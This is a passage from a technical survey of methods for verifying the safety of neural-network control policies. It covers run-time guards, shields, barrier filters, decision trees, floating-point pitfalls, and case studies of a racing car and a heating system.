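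However, the proof shows only that trajectories converge while they remain in the region, not that they remain there. In simulation, some trajectories left the region and later returned. Harapanahalli and colleagues also give a condition under which the quadrotor stays inside. The simplest form of this condition covers a hovering quadrotor only if the starting error, combined over all ten variables, is below about 0.06 (in metres, metres per second and radians), far less than the width of the region suggests. The guaranteed convergence is slow, with the distance halving only every seven seconds. The method also does not yet limit the control inputs, so the policy could output commands that exceed what the motors can deliver.

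### Keeping the weights in a safe set

Every method so far can fail to produce a verifiable policy. An alternative is to identify a set of safe policies first and keep the weights inside it. For policies of the form u = kx + c, the toy system never leaves the safe set if

|1.1 + k| + |c| ≤ 0.95.

If an update violates this condition, the program can move k and c to the nearest values that satisfy it. The policy is then safe throughout training, whatever the reward.

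*Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) applies this idea to ReLU networks, which are linear on each of many regions. The method divides the state space into cells and the possible values of k and c into groups. For each cell and each group, reachability analysis determines which cells the system could enter next. The method discards groups that could lead to an obstacle. After each training update, it projects the weights so that the network's linear pieces belong to the remaining groups.

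This guarantees that the trained network avoids obstacles, but not that it reaches its goal. Sun and Shoukry guide training towards groups that are likely to reach the goal, then verify the result and retrain parts of the network if necessary. The method has to divide up both the states and the controller's parameters, which limits the size of the system it can handle. A linear controller with six state variables and two actions has 14 parameters, so the analysis would have to divide a 20-dimensional space.

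### Safe updates after deployment

A verified policy may need further training, for example because its task changes, and any change in its weights invalidates the original proof. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computes in advance how far the weights can move without making the policy unsafe on its original task.

The method requires a finite set of states and a label for every state-action pair indicating whether the action could lead directly to an unsafe state. It considers each state that has at least one unsafe action. The policy assigns a probability to every action but always takes the most likely one when deployed. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability is above M/(M + 1), the most likely action must be safe. With two safe actions, for example, a total above 2/3 means at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe actions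 together have less than 1/3.

The method searches for the largest box of weights around the current policy in which this condition holds. It computes interval bounds for fixed states and a range of weights, instead of fixed weights and a range of states. Any standard algorithm can then train the policy on the new task, as long as the program clips each weight back into the box after every update.

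In the toy system, the current policy has k = −0.6 and c = 0, and the largest such box around it allows k and c to each change by up to 0.225. Every policy in this box is safe, but the box excludes k = −1.1, which is also safe and cancels the growth of x completely. Good policies for the new task may therefore lie outside the box, and looser bounds make the box even smaller.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes, which are in different places in the old and new tasks. In Poisoned Apple, the agent has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights but doesn't forbid them, and averaged the results over ten runs.

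| Environment | Method | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Unrestricted training | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Elastic weight consolidation | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Unrestricted training | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | Elastic weight consolidation | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
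| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt preserved safety without reducing reward on the new task, except for a slight drop on a larger 8×8 grid. On Poisoned Apple, all three methods produced only safe episodes. The other two methods' policies still chose unsafe actions in about 7 per cent of the states where such actions exist, but their trajectories never reached those states. SafeAdapt did not preserve the original policy's reward of 1.96 on the old task.

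The guarantee covers only the old task. If the new task has holes in different places, the old labels do not mark them as dangerous, so the updated policy could be unsafe there. The guarantee also applies only when the agent takes its most likely action. During training, the agent usually samples actions at random to explore, so it could still choose an unsafe one.

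## Verifying a simpler policy or a run-time guard

A designer can verify a smaller object instead of proving that a large network is safe. One option is a guard, a small program that checks each action at run time and replaces dangerous ones. Another is a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, that replaces the network.

The toy system needs only a small guard, because we already know that every action with |1.1x + u| ≤ 0.95 is safe. The guard moves the network's action to the nearest value that meets this condition. At x = 1 the allowed actions run from −2.05 to −0.15, so if the network outputs 0.6, the guard outputs −0.15. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds for a network of any size, even during training.

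### Three premises

Let S be a set that contains every starting state and no unsafe ones. The system never leaves S if:

1. The guard is correct. From any state in S, it lets through only actions that keep the next state in S for every permitted disturbance.
2. A safe action always exists. Every state in S has at least one such action within the limits of the motors or brakes.
3. The guard receives the true state in time to change the action.

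The proof is the usual induction for invariant sets. In practice, any of the premises can fail.

A guard can fail because its model or its list of constraints is wrong. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a filter whose guarantee holds only if the model's error stays within a fixed margin. Between 0.3 and 95 per cent of the errors fell within that margin, depending on which trained policy was running. On a quadrotor task, the system never violated the constraints included in the filter, but it violated constraints the filter left out on 12.6 per cent of steps.

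The second premise fails for a car that is going too fast to stop in time. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, a car needs 25 metres to stop, so no action can prevent a crash if a wall is 24 metres away. S must leave out such states, so that the guard brakes earlier. The premise also fails in the toy system if the action is limited to ±0.1. From x = 0.7, the worst disturbance then pushes the state out of the safe set in ten steps even when the control action opposes it at full strength, and S shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.5.

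Timing and measurement errors can also make a guard brake too late. If the guard reacts a tenth of a second late, the car travels another 2 metres, so it has to start braking at 27 metres. If the speedometer shows 19 metres per second instead of 20, the guard calculates a stopping distance of 22.6 metres and brakes too late. A guard can allow for measurement error by checking every state consistent with the reading, but only if the designer knows a bound on the error. In the toy system, with readings wrong by up to 0.1, the limit falls from 0.95 to 0.84.

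### Shields computed from a model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the guard in advance from a simplified model with finitely many states. It treats safety as a game against an environment that makes the worst possible moves. The program marks all unsafe states, then marks every state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The unmarked states form S.

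Suppose a car is d cells from a cliff and moves v cells per step. At each step it can change v by at most one before it moves, and it goes over the edge when d reaches zero. With d = 3 and v = 3, it can slow only to 2, which leaves it one cell from the edge. It can then slow only to 1, which takes it over. The program therefore marks this state. With d = 6 and v = 2, the shield blocks acceleration because speeding up to 3 would put the car in the marked state, even though it would still be three cells from the edge.

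The shield can list the safe actions for the learner before each decision, or correct the chosen action afterwards. Either way, it interferes only when an action could be unsafe. The simplified model must include everything the real system can do, but it can leave out details that don't affect safety. Like any grid, the model becomes too large when the system has many variables.

Some shields limit risk instead of eliminating it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates the risk of every action in every state of a grid world and removes actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. *ProSh* (2025) estimates risk with a learned network, so its guarantee depends on that network's accuracy, which brings back some of the reliance on learned networks that a guard is meant to avoid.

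### Filters that change an action as little as possible

For continuous actions, a designer can use a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u. If the network proposes the action u₀, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

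The left side of the constraint is the rate at which h changes, so this is the barrier condition for continuous time. Because the constraint is linear in u, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly at every step.

For the car, let h = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after full braking. If u is the acceleration, the constraint becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

At 35 metres and 20 metres per second, with a = 8, h is 10 metres. With α = 1, the car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more. The filter raises any weaker braking to this value and leaves stronger braking alone. When h is zero, it requires full braking, which the car can still do. At 24 metres and the same speed, it requires 8.4, which is more than the brakes can deliver. Ames and colleagues state the program without limits on u, so an engineer has to check separately that the required action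 is possible. *FAITH* (2026) points out that if no action satisfies the constraint, the program doesn't identify the least harmful action.

*FAITH* also notes that the smallest change to an action is not necessarily the one that reduces reward the least. Suppose a robot drives straight at a wide wall with its goal on the other side. The filter removes the robot's forward motion, and because it has no sideways motion, it stops. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how such filters can create stable resting points away from the goal, where the robot is safe but never finishes its task.

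### A filter built from a backup policy

The hardest part is finding a large S for a system with many variables. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing S in advance. They prove by conventional methods that a simple controller can keep the system within a small set around a resting point, then train a backup policy to reach that small set quickly and safely. S consists of all states from which the backup policy safely reaches the small set within a fixed time.

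At run time, the filter simulates the backup from the current state and allows only actions after which the backup can still bring the system to safety. The filter always allows the backup's own action, so every state in S has a safe action. The backup network doesn't need to be verified, because a worse backup only makes S smaller.

The main test used a quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to follow a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 metres, under a ceiling of 3 metres, so it could not follow the path exactly. Each row covers 10,000 episodes, 1,000 for each of ten trained policies.

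| Method | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Filter with hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| MPS, an earlier shield | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Standard barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| High penalty for violations, no guard | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

The learned backup made a large difference because it could recover from 69 per cent of the relevant states near the ceiling, compared with 36 per cent for the hand-designed one. The unguarded policy was more accurate than three of the guarded ones and exceeded the ceiling by at most 4 millimetres, so a poor guard can reduce performance more than a well-chosen penalty does. However, the penalty does not guarantee that the policy will stay below the ceiling in the next episode.

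The filter takes 0.62 milliseconds per decision. Its guarantee assumes a known model without disturbances, a start inside S and control updates that are frequent enough. The filter checks the simulated backup only at a finite number of moments and relies on Lipschitz conditions for the time in between. On a separate lane-keeping task, where each method could change its action only at fixed intervals, MPS was safe in 97.8 per cent of episodes.

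### Handing control to a verified fallback

A guard can also switch to another controller instead of adjusting the action, a design called the Simplex architecture. A monitor lets the unverified controller act until the system approaches the edge of the region where a fallback controller is known to work, then switches to the fallback. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to work by Sha in 2001 and describes later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

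Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the size of that region limits how much freedom the network has. In the toy system, the fallback u = −0.6x works for every |x| ≤ 1. If its certificate covers only |x| ≤ 0.5, the monitor has to keep the network within half of the safe set.

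An early pipeline, from *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021), used linear controllers as the fallback. It generated ten of them, used reachable sets to find a safe order for applying them, and switched between them every 100 steps. A neural network controlled the system as long as the next state was sure to stay in the verified sets. Training with this shield caused no safety violations, whereas ordinary training caused 959 on a cart and pole. The shielded networks also earned more reward than ordinary ones on 19 of 24 benchmarks.

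The pipeline verified controllers for systems with up to 896 state variables in 49 minutes on average. That is far more variables than in any system in the previous sections, but the dynamics were linear with bounded noise, and the largest system was 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model. Xiong and Jagannathan did not train neural networks for the two largest systems because learning a reasonable policy would have taken too long. The largest system with both a shield and a trained network had 224 variables.

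### The 2026 policy wrapper

The CALF-Wrapper in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses a fallback to guarantee that the system eventually reaches a goal, if the fallback can reach it from every state. The wrapper does not prevent collisions or other safety violations on the way.

The wrapper records the initial value given by the critic, a network trained alongside the policy to estimate future reward. Whenever the current value exceeds the recorded one by at least a threshold ν, the learned policy may act and the wrapper records the new value. Otherwise, the learned policy acts with a probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback acts the rest of the time. Inside the goal, the fallback always acts.

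The critic's value has an upper limit, so it can rise by ν only finitely many times. The random choices also stop eventually, because their probabilities have a finite sum. From some point on, only the fallback acts, and it reaches the goal. The proof doesn't require an accurate critic.

But this may take a long time. If the critic starts at −100 with a limit of 0, and ν is 0.05, the learned policy could act 2,000 times through the first rule alone. The test episodes lasted only 200 to 1,500 steps. The table shows the average reward of well-trained policies over 100 episodes and, in brackets, the share of episodes that ended in the goal. The wrapper used a cautious setting that Malaniya and colleagues recommend.

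| Task | Fallback | Learned policy | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) |
| Cart and pole, swinging up | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) |

On a fourth task, where a robot can collect treasure on its way to the goal, the wrapper raised the reward from the fallback's −30 to 33. The wrapper outperformed both of its parts on the three tasks in the table, although the fallback supplied about 85 per cent of the actions. The wrapper took less than 0.3 milliseconds per step.

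The results depended on the learned policy and the settings. With a poorly trained policy for the underwater vehicle, the wrapper's reward was −1,889, much worse than the fallback alone. With a poor pendulum policy and the most permissive setting, only 2 per cent of episodes ended in the goal. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't limit how long reaching the goal can take, but a vehicle with a limited battery needs such a limit.

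### Decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action by comparing one variable at a time with a threshold. For the toy system, one such tree outputs −0.6 if x > 0.5, 0.6 if x < −0.5, and zero otherwise. If x is between 0.5 and 1, the next state lies between −0.10 and 0.55. By symmetry, if x is between −1 and −0.5, the next state lies between −0.55 and 0.10. If x is between −0.5 and 0.5, it lies between −0.60 and 0.60. These three interval calculations prove that the system never leaves the safe set. They lose no information about how the action depends on the state, because the action is constant within each range.

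VIPER (2018) trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network and then verifies the tree. The proof covers only the tree, so the tree has to run in place of the network. VIPER's developers proved that one such tree keeps a pole balanced on a cart for the first ten steps.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, start from decision trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. Their verifier splits the set of reachable states along the tree's thresholds, moves each piece forward one step, and repeats. If a piece becomes unsafe, the verifier traces it back (ten steps for the cart and pole) to states where the policy may still be able to avoid the failure. Half of the new training episodes start from such states. After training, the verifier checks the tree again.

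On the cart and pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 over 48 runs. The same procedure without counterexamples reached at least 85.2. The verifier did not prove all 200 steps safe in any run, mostly because it ran out of memory as the number of pieces grew. The average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

The method worked better on a task with two state variables, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. None of the 12 original trees had a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 runs had such a proof, compared with 46 without counterexamples, and average return rose from 84 to 92.

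König and colleagues also showed that a policy with a high return can still be unsafe. They tried to verify six cart-and-pole policies with nearly perfect returns, but could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed the failures.

### Compared with verifying the network

The table compares these methods with the network proofs in earlier sections. The tasks differ, so it shows what researchers have achieved but not which method is best.

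| Object of the proof | State variables | Length of guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, by reachable sets | 12 | 15 steps | 16% less reward than the best unverified policy |
| Network, by a Lyapunov function | 8 | Unlimited | Over 9 hours to check one condition |
| Filter with learned backup | 10 | Unlimited | Model and simulation needed at run time |
| Linear controllers as a shield | 896, linear dynamics | 1,000 steps | Reward from 40% lower to 3.6 times as high, on up to 224 variables |
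| Decision tree, cart and pole | 4 | 93 steps on average | 15% less return |
| Decision tree, car in a valley | 2 | 200 steps | None |

The main obstacle to verifying networks is that the work grows quickly with the number of state variables, and decision trees have not yet overcome it. Guards have a clearer advantage, because their proofs remain valid when the network changes and the network can be far too large for any verifier. But the guard's sensors, model and computer have to work at every step, while a verified network does not need them once the proof is complete.

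A policy can also come to depend on its guard. When Yun and colleagues trained the quadrotor policy with the filter and then removed the filter, no episode was safe. Adding the filter only after training also gave 100 per cent safety, but tracking errors were 41 to 45 per cent larger than with joint training. Training with the guard therefore improves performance, but the policy may offer no protection if the guard fails.

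## When the model of the system is wrong or unknown

Every proof so far, whether about a network, a decision tree or a guard, is a proof about equations. It applies to a real machine only if five premises hold:

1. The model contains the real behaviour, so whatever the machine does next, the model allows it.
2. Disturbances stay within their stated bounds.
3. The machine starts in the verified set.
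4. The deployed code computes the function that the verifier analysed.
5. The policy has not changed since the proof.

Most verification methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. Marzari and colleagues list model errors, disturbances and changing conditions among the field's open problems.

A wrong number in the model may be harmless. Suppose x in the toy system grows by a factor of a at each step instead of 1.1. With the policy u = −0.6x, the next state is (a − 0.6)x + w, so the system stays safe for any growth factor up to 1.55. Leaving behaviour out of the model is more dangerous. If the motor responds one step late, no push arrives during the first step, and a system that starts at x = 1 moves to 1.1.

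Bounds on disturbances often come from measurements, which may not include the worst case. If none of 10,000 independent recorded gusts exceeds 0.05, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that larger gusts occur in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000 steps. If the controller acts ten times a second, a larger gust could still occur every five or six minutes. The toy system can tolerate a gust of 0.5, but many verified systems have smaller safety margins.

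The starting state is easier to control, because a program can check whether the measured state lies in the verified set before it hands control to the policy. In the docking study, for example, it would have to check the spacecraft's speed as well as its position. The designer can usually keep the policy fixed too, but retraining or compressing the network requires a new proof unless a method such as SafeAdapt has computed in advance how far the weights can safely change.

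### Rounding errors and deployed code

Verifiers usually analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives an example in double-precision arithmetic with downward rounding. Computed from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, so one network can give different outputs for the same input.

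In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point errors to refute the guarantees of MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They tested it on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs. They took images that MIPVerify had declared robust and darkened each one until it was barely still verified as robust. They then searched the permitted changes for an image close to the decision boundary, and altered its pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ until the network's answer changed. They tried 32 images for each classifier with five ways of running the network, and found false guarantees in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which is faster but less precise than the other four methods, accounted for 32 of the 82.

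Jia and Rinard chose images close to the point where the verifier's verdict changes, so their result does not show that rounding affects ordinary inputs. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, could not certify any of the darkened digits because its bounds are somewhat loose. But Jia and Rinard also made CROWN give wrong verdicts when they could choose the network's weights.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found a similar pattern for certificates that use Lipschitz bounds. A search on three normally trained image classifiers found no false certificates at the usual perturbation sizes. The false certificates Murray did find were for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. This makes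 almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it introduces large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, yet at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false, as were at least 7.9 per cent of those for a similarly altered photograph classifier.

The same trick can be applied to the toy policy. Suppose the code computes u = (10⁸ − 0.6x) − 10⁸. In exact arithmetic this equals −0.6x, so the safety proof applies. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so 10⁸ − 0.6x rounds to 10⁸. The action is therefore always zero, and from x = 1 the state moves to 1.1.

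Murray's remedy is to bound the difference between the exact and rounded outputs and require a margin large enough to cover it. The check takes milliseconds per image and rejects every certificate that the searches had refuted. It also rejects some valid ones, but this loss was substantial only on the photograph classifier. In a control proof, the rounding error can count as an extra disturbance. For the original toy policy, this error is roughly 10⁻⁷, and the margin is 0.45.

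Verifying the code directly would avoid the gap between network and program, but current tools are not ready. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs containing networks or parts of networks. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 per cent. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and unit outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are coarse enough, rounding each result to the nearest multiple eliminates the numerical error.

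### The F1/10 racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, verified policies for a small autonomous racing car and then used them to drive the real car. The car travels along a hallway with right-angle turns at constant throttle, reaching about 2.4 metres per second. Ten times a second, the policy receives distances measured by a LiDAR, a laser sensor, and sets the steering angle.

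The model has four state variables (two for position, one for speed and one for heading) and calculates each LiDAR reading from the car's position relative to the walls. These readings are hard to bound. If a wall is 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading of a beam perpendicular to the wall by less than a millimetre, but changes the reading of a beam 75 degrees from the perpendicular by about 27 centimetres. Near a corner, a beam may also hit either of two walls, so the verifier has to follow both possibilities.

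Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 networks that use 21 beams. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. The reward penalised sharp steering, partly because smoother policies are easier to verify. They trained half the networks with the DDPG algorithm and half with TD3, a more stable successor. The safety property was that a car starting anywhere within a strip 20 centimetres wide stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn.

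The verifier Verisig proved this for 10 of the 12 networks. It had to divide the strip into pieces 0.2 or 0.5 centimetres wide, and each piece took between one and six and a half hours on average. At most a fifth of this time was spent analysing the network, and the rest went to the car and its LiDAR. The full LiDAR scan has 1,081 beams. With 41 beams, Verisig finished 98 of 100 pieces for one network, and with 61 it could not verify any network.

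The researchers then drove the car through a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They tested each network in ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Training algorithm | Verified | Networks | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
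| DDPG | Yes | 4 | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| DDPG | No | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| TD3 | Yes | 6 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Total | | 12 | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

With the reflective surfaces covered, the car mostly behaved as the model predicted. In a separate check with the car standing still, over 90 per cent of the readings without reflections were within 5 centimetres of the model's values. But the car still crashed in 10 of 100 runs under the verified networks, although the proof ruled out any crash. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to remaining LiDAR faults. When a shiny surface deflects a beam, the sensor reports open space in that direction.

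In the unmodified hallway, such faults were common. One verified network crashed in all ten runs, while one unverified network was safe in eight. Among the DDPG networks, the verified ones were no safer than the others. The TD3 networks did much better than the DDPG networks, so the training algorithm predicted real performance better than verification did. Ten runs per network allow only rough comparisons, since even ten safe runs rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

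The researchers reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five random beams near the turn. Four networks were then safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs in the unmodified hallway. A model can therefore include these faults, but the researchers could not train a policy that tolerated them. Verification would also be harder, because there are 20,349 ways to lose five of 21 beams at each step.

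### The heating study

In the racing study, the researchers had equations for the car. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, August 2026) certifies a policy for a system available only as a simulation. The simulation covers eight heating and cooling zones, based on houses at a research site in Morocco. Every ten minutes, the policy receives 84 state variables, including temperatures, weather and occupancy, and sets a heating and a cooling target for each zone. The safety property is that all eight zone temperatures stay between 20 and 26°C.

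The proof uses the covering argument. It compares any state with a similar state in the simulation records, and bounds how much the next temperatures can differ. This bound, the buffer, is the sum of four products:

| Source of the difference | Lipschitz constant | Covering radius | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone temperatures | 34.616 | 0.0107 | 0.372°C |
| Other state variables | 309.970 | 0.00089 | 0.277°C |
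| The policy's actions | 13.517 × 8.298 | 0.00296 | 0.332°C |
| Disturbances | 160.282 | 0.00010 | 0.016°C |

The total is 0.997°C, so if every next temperature in the records is at least that far inside the comfort band, every state close enough to a record also leads to temperatures inside the band. The policy's Lipschitz constant, 8.298, is an upper bound from LipSDP, but the other constants are estimates from simulation data.

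Ziadi and colleagues report a safety margin of 2.003°C, which is half the width of the band (3°C) minus the buffer. This margin shows only that the band is wide enough to leave some room after subtracting the buffer from both ends, not that temperatures stay 2°C away from the limits.

The certified policy also differs from the one in the study's main comparison. That earlier policy let at least one zone leave the comfort band in 15.4 per cent of time steps, against 46.6 per cent for a rule-based controller. Because of these violations, it could not have received a valid certificate. For the certificate, the researchers retrained the policy with a weight of 0.99 on comfort and 0.01 on energy. The abstract reports both results without mentioning the retraining.

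### Testing the heating proof

The theorem requires every next temperature in the records to lie between 20.997 and 25.003°C, but the text establishes only that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26°C throughout the year. A next temperature of 20.5°C would fit this description, yet with a buffer of 0.997°C, a similar state could lead to about 19.5°C.

The covering radii are a more serious problem. Ziadi and colleagues find the distance from each recorded state to the nearest other record and use the largest of these distances as the radius. Some states can be farther than this from every record, although they argue that none can. If the data are at 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01, each point has a neighbour 0.01 away, so the method gives a radius of 0.01. But the state 0.505 is 0.495 away from the nearest point, almost 50 times the radius. Simulated trajectories are likely to produce such clusters because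 successive states tend to be similar.

The true radii must be far larger for the proof to cover the whole comfort band. Placing a record within 0.0107°C of every combination of eight temperatures between 20 and 26°C would take more than 10¹⁹ records, even ignoring the other 76 variables, and a simulated year provides only 52,560. But if the true radii were just over three times the reported ones, the buffer would exceed 3°C and the proof would fail. The argument might still work for states very close to the records, but the researchers would then have to show that the system never leaves that smaller region.

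The estimated Lipschitz constants can also be too low, because the steepest part of a function may lie between samples. Suppose a function is 0 up to 0.4, rises steadily to 1 at 0.5, and stays there. From the four points above, the largest slope we can calculate is about 1, but the true constant is 10. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) shows that a similar estimate from noisy data is close to the true constant with high probability, given enough samples.

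"Enough" depends heavily on the number of variables. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers the chance that an estimate from n random samples falls short by more than δ. For d input variables, this chance is at most

3·exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)),

where κ depends on d. For δ = 0.1, the power of δ is 0.1 with one variable and 10⁻¹⁵ with eight. The heating policy's state has 84.

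Some of the heating constants look too high instead. A constant of 34.6 for the zone temperatures would allow a difference of 0.1°C to grow to almost 3.5°C in ten minutes, which is implausible for a building. The pairs of records probably differed in other ways too, since the method requires only an approximate match. But a constant that is too high where there are data may still be too low to give a valid bound elsewhere.

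Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on these estimates and on the conditions in the data. They also note that the simulator uses idealised equipment and fixed occupancy schedules. Even for the simulated building, the published argument does not prove that temperatures will always stay within the band.

### Proofs that leave room for error

If we can bound a model's error, we can add that bound to the disturbance. Suppose the real next state of the toy system differs from the model's by at most e. We then need to prove safety for disturbances up to 0.05 + e, and the proof works for any e up to 0.45. The cause of the error does not matter, but a larger disturbance makes proofs harder, and we still have to justify the bound. For the racing car, a few missing beams could change the steering angle so much that a useful bound might not exist.

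The same approach can justify replacing one controller with another. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts with a controller that repeatedly optimises a predicted trajectory and is designed to tolerate errors up to a certain size. A network that imitates this controller to within that error keeps its safety and stability guarantees. In the toy system, any network whose action stays within 0.45 of −0.6x is safe. With random disturbances, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

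*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) builds a margin for prediction error into the certificate. The value of an ordinary certificate V must fall by at least ε between the current state and the predicted next state. The value of a robust certificate must fall for every state within a distance δ of the predicted one. If V has Lipschitz constant L, its value at these states is at most Lδ higher than at the predicted state, so it still falls by at least ε − Lδ. V therefore remains valid under any disturbance smaller than ε/L, which is 0.01 per step if, for example, ε = 0.01 and L = 1.

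Wang and colleagues tested several ways to train such certificates. Penalising large Lipschitz constants gave the best guarantees, raising the certified disturbance from 0.0015 to 0.0084 for a pendulum and from 0.0094 to 0.0172 for spacecraft docking. In docking simulations with harmful disturbances of up to 0.03, the success rate rose from 41 to 100 per cent. With random disturbances of up to 0.05, every method succeeded in every run, so random tests would not have revealed the difference.

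These certificates jump at the edges of the goal and the unsafe set, like the filtered certificates in the earlier docking study. The Lipschitz argument alone does not cover a step across such an edge, but the certified figures are still valid because the verifier Marabou checked the disturbed next states directly. As with any disturbance bound, the user has to know that the real error stays below δ. Wang and colleagues leave sensor errors to future work.

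### Learned models with error bounds

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, estimate the model's error from data. Let b be the largest distance from any point in a region to the nearest data point. For the four points above, b is 0.495 on the interval from 0 to 1.01. If the model's error is at most e at the data points, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the error, then the error anywhere in the region is at most

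Lb + e.

In one example, L is 0.19, b is 0.36 and e is 0.12, so the bound is 0.19. L describes only the difference between the model and the real system, so it can be small even if the system changes rapidly. The planner keeps the system in regions with enough data, so the data doesn't have to cover the whole state space.

To reduce the risk of underestimating L, Knuth and colleagues take the largest slope in each of many batches of samples. They fit a probability distribution to these maxima and use it to estimate the largest possible slope, adding a margin so that the estimate is at least as large as the true constant with a chosen probability. The method needs three such constants, so if each estimate is correct with 97.5 per cent probability, the whole guarantee holds with about 93 per cent probability. When it holds, the guarantee covers unlimited time rather than a single run.

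The probability is exact only in the limit of infinite batch size. The method also requires independent samples, a system without randomness, and at least as many controls as state variables. A robot arm with velocity control can meet the last condition, but the racing car cannot because it has four state variables and one steering command.

### Statistical guarantees

Some methods do not need a model at all. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, describe the scenario approach, which draws N random states, observes what the system does next from each, and finds a certificate that satisfies its conditions at all of them. If the certificate comes from a convex optimisation problem with k variables, and

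N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + k),

then with confidence 1 − β, the conditions fail for at most a share ε of new random states. With k = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, this takes 6,606 samples. For ε equal to one in a million, it takes 66 million. The number of state variables affects the formula only through k.

However, ε is a share of states, not of runs. A racing car's certificate might fail in only 1 per cent of states, but if these are all at the same corner, every run could end in a crash. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) samples whole trajectories, so its guarantee applies to new trajectories. Its certificate is a neural network, for which the formula above does not hold, so the method uses a theory of compression. The guarantee is stronger if a small part of the data is enough to produce the same certificate as the full data set. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis*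 (2025) applies the same theory to systems with discrete steps.

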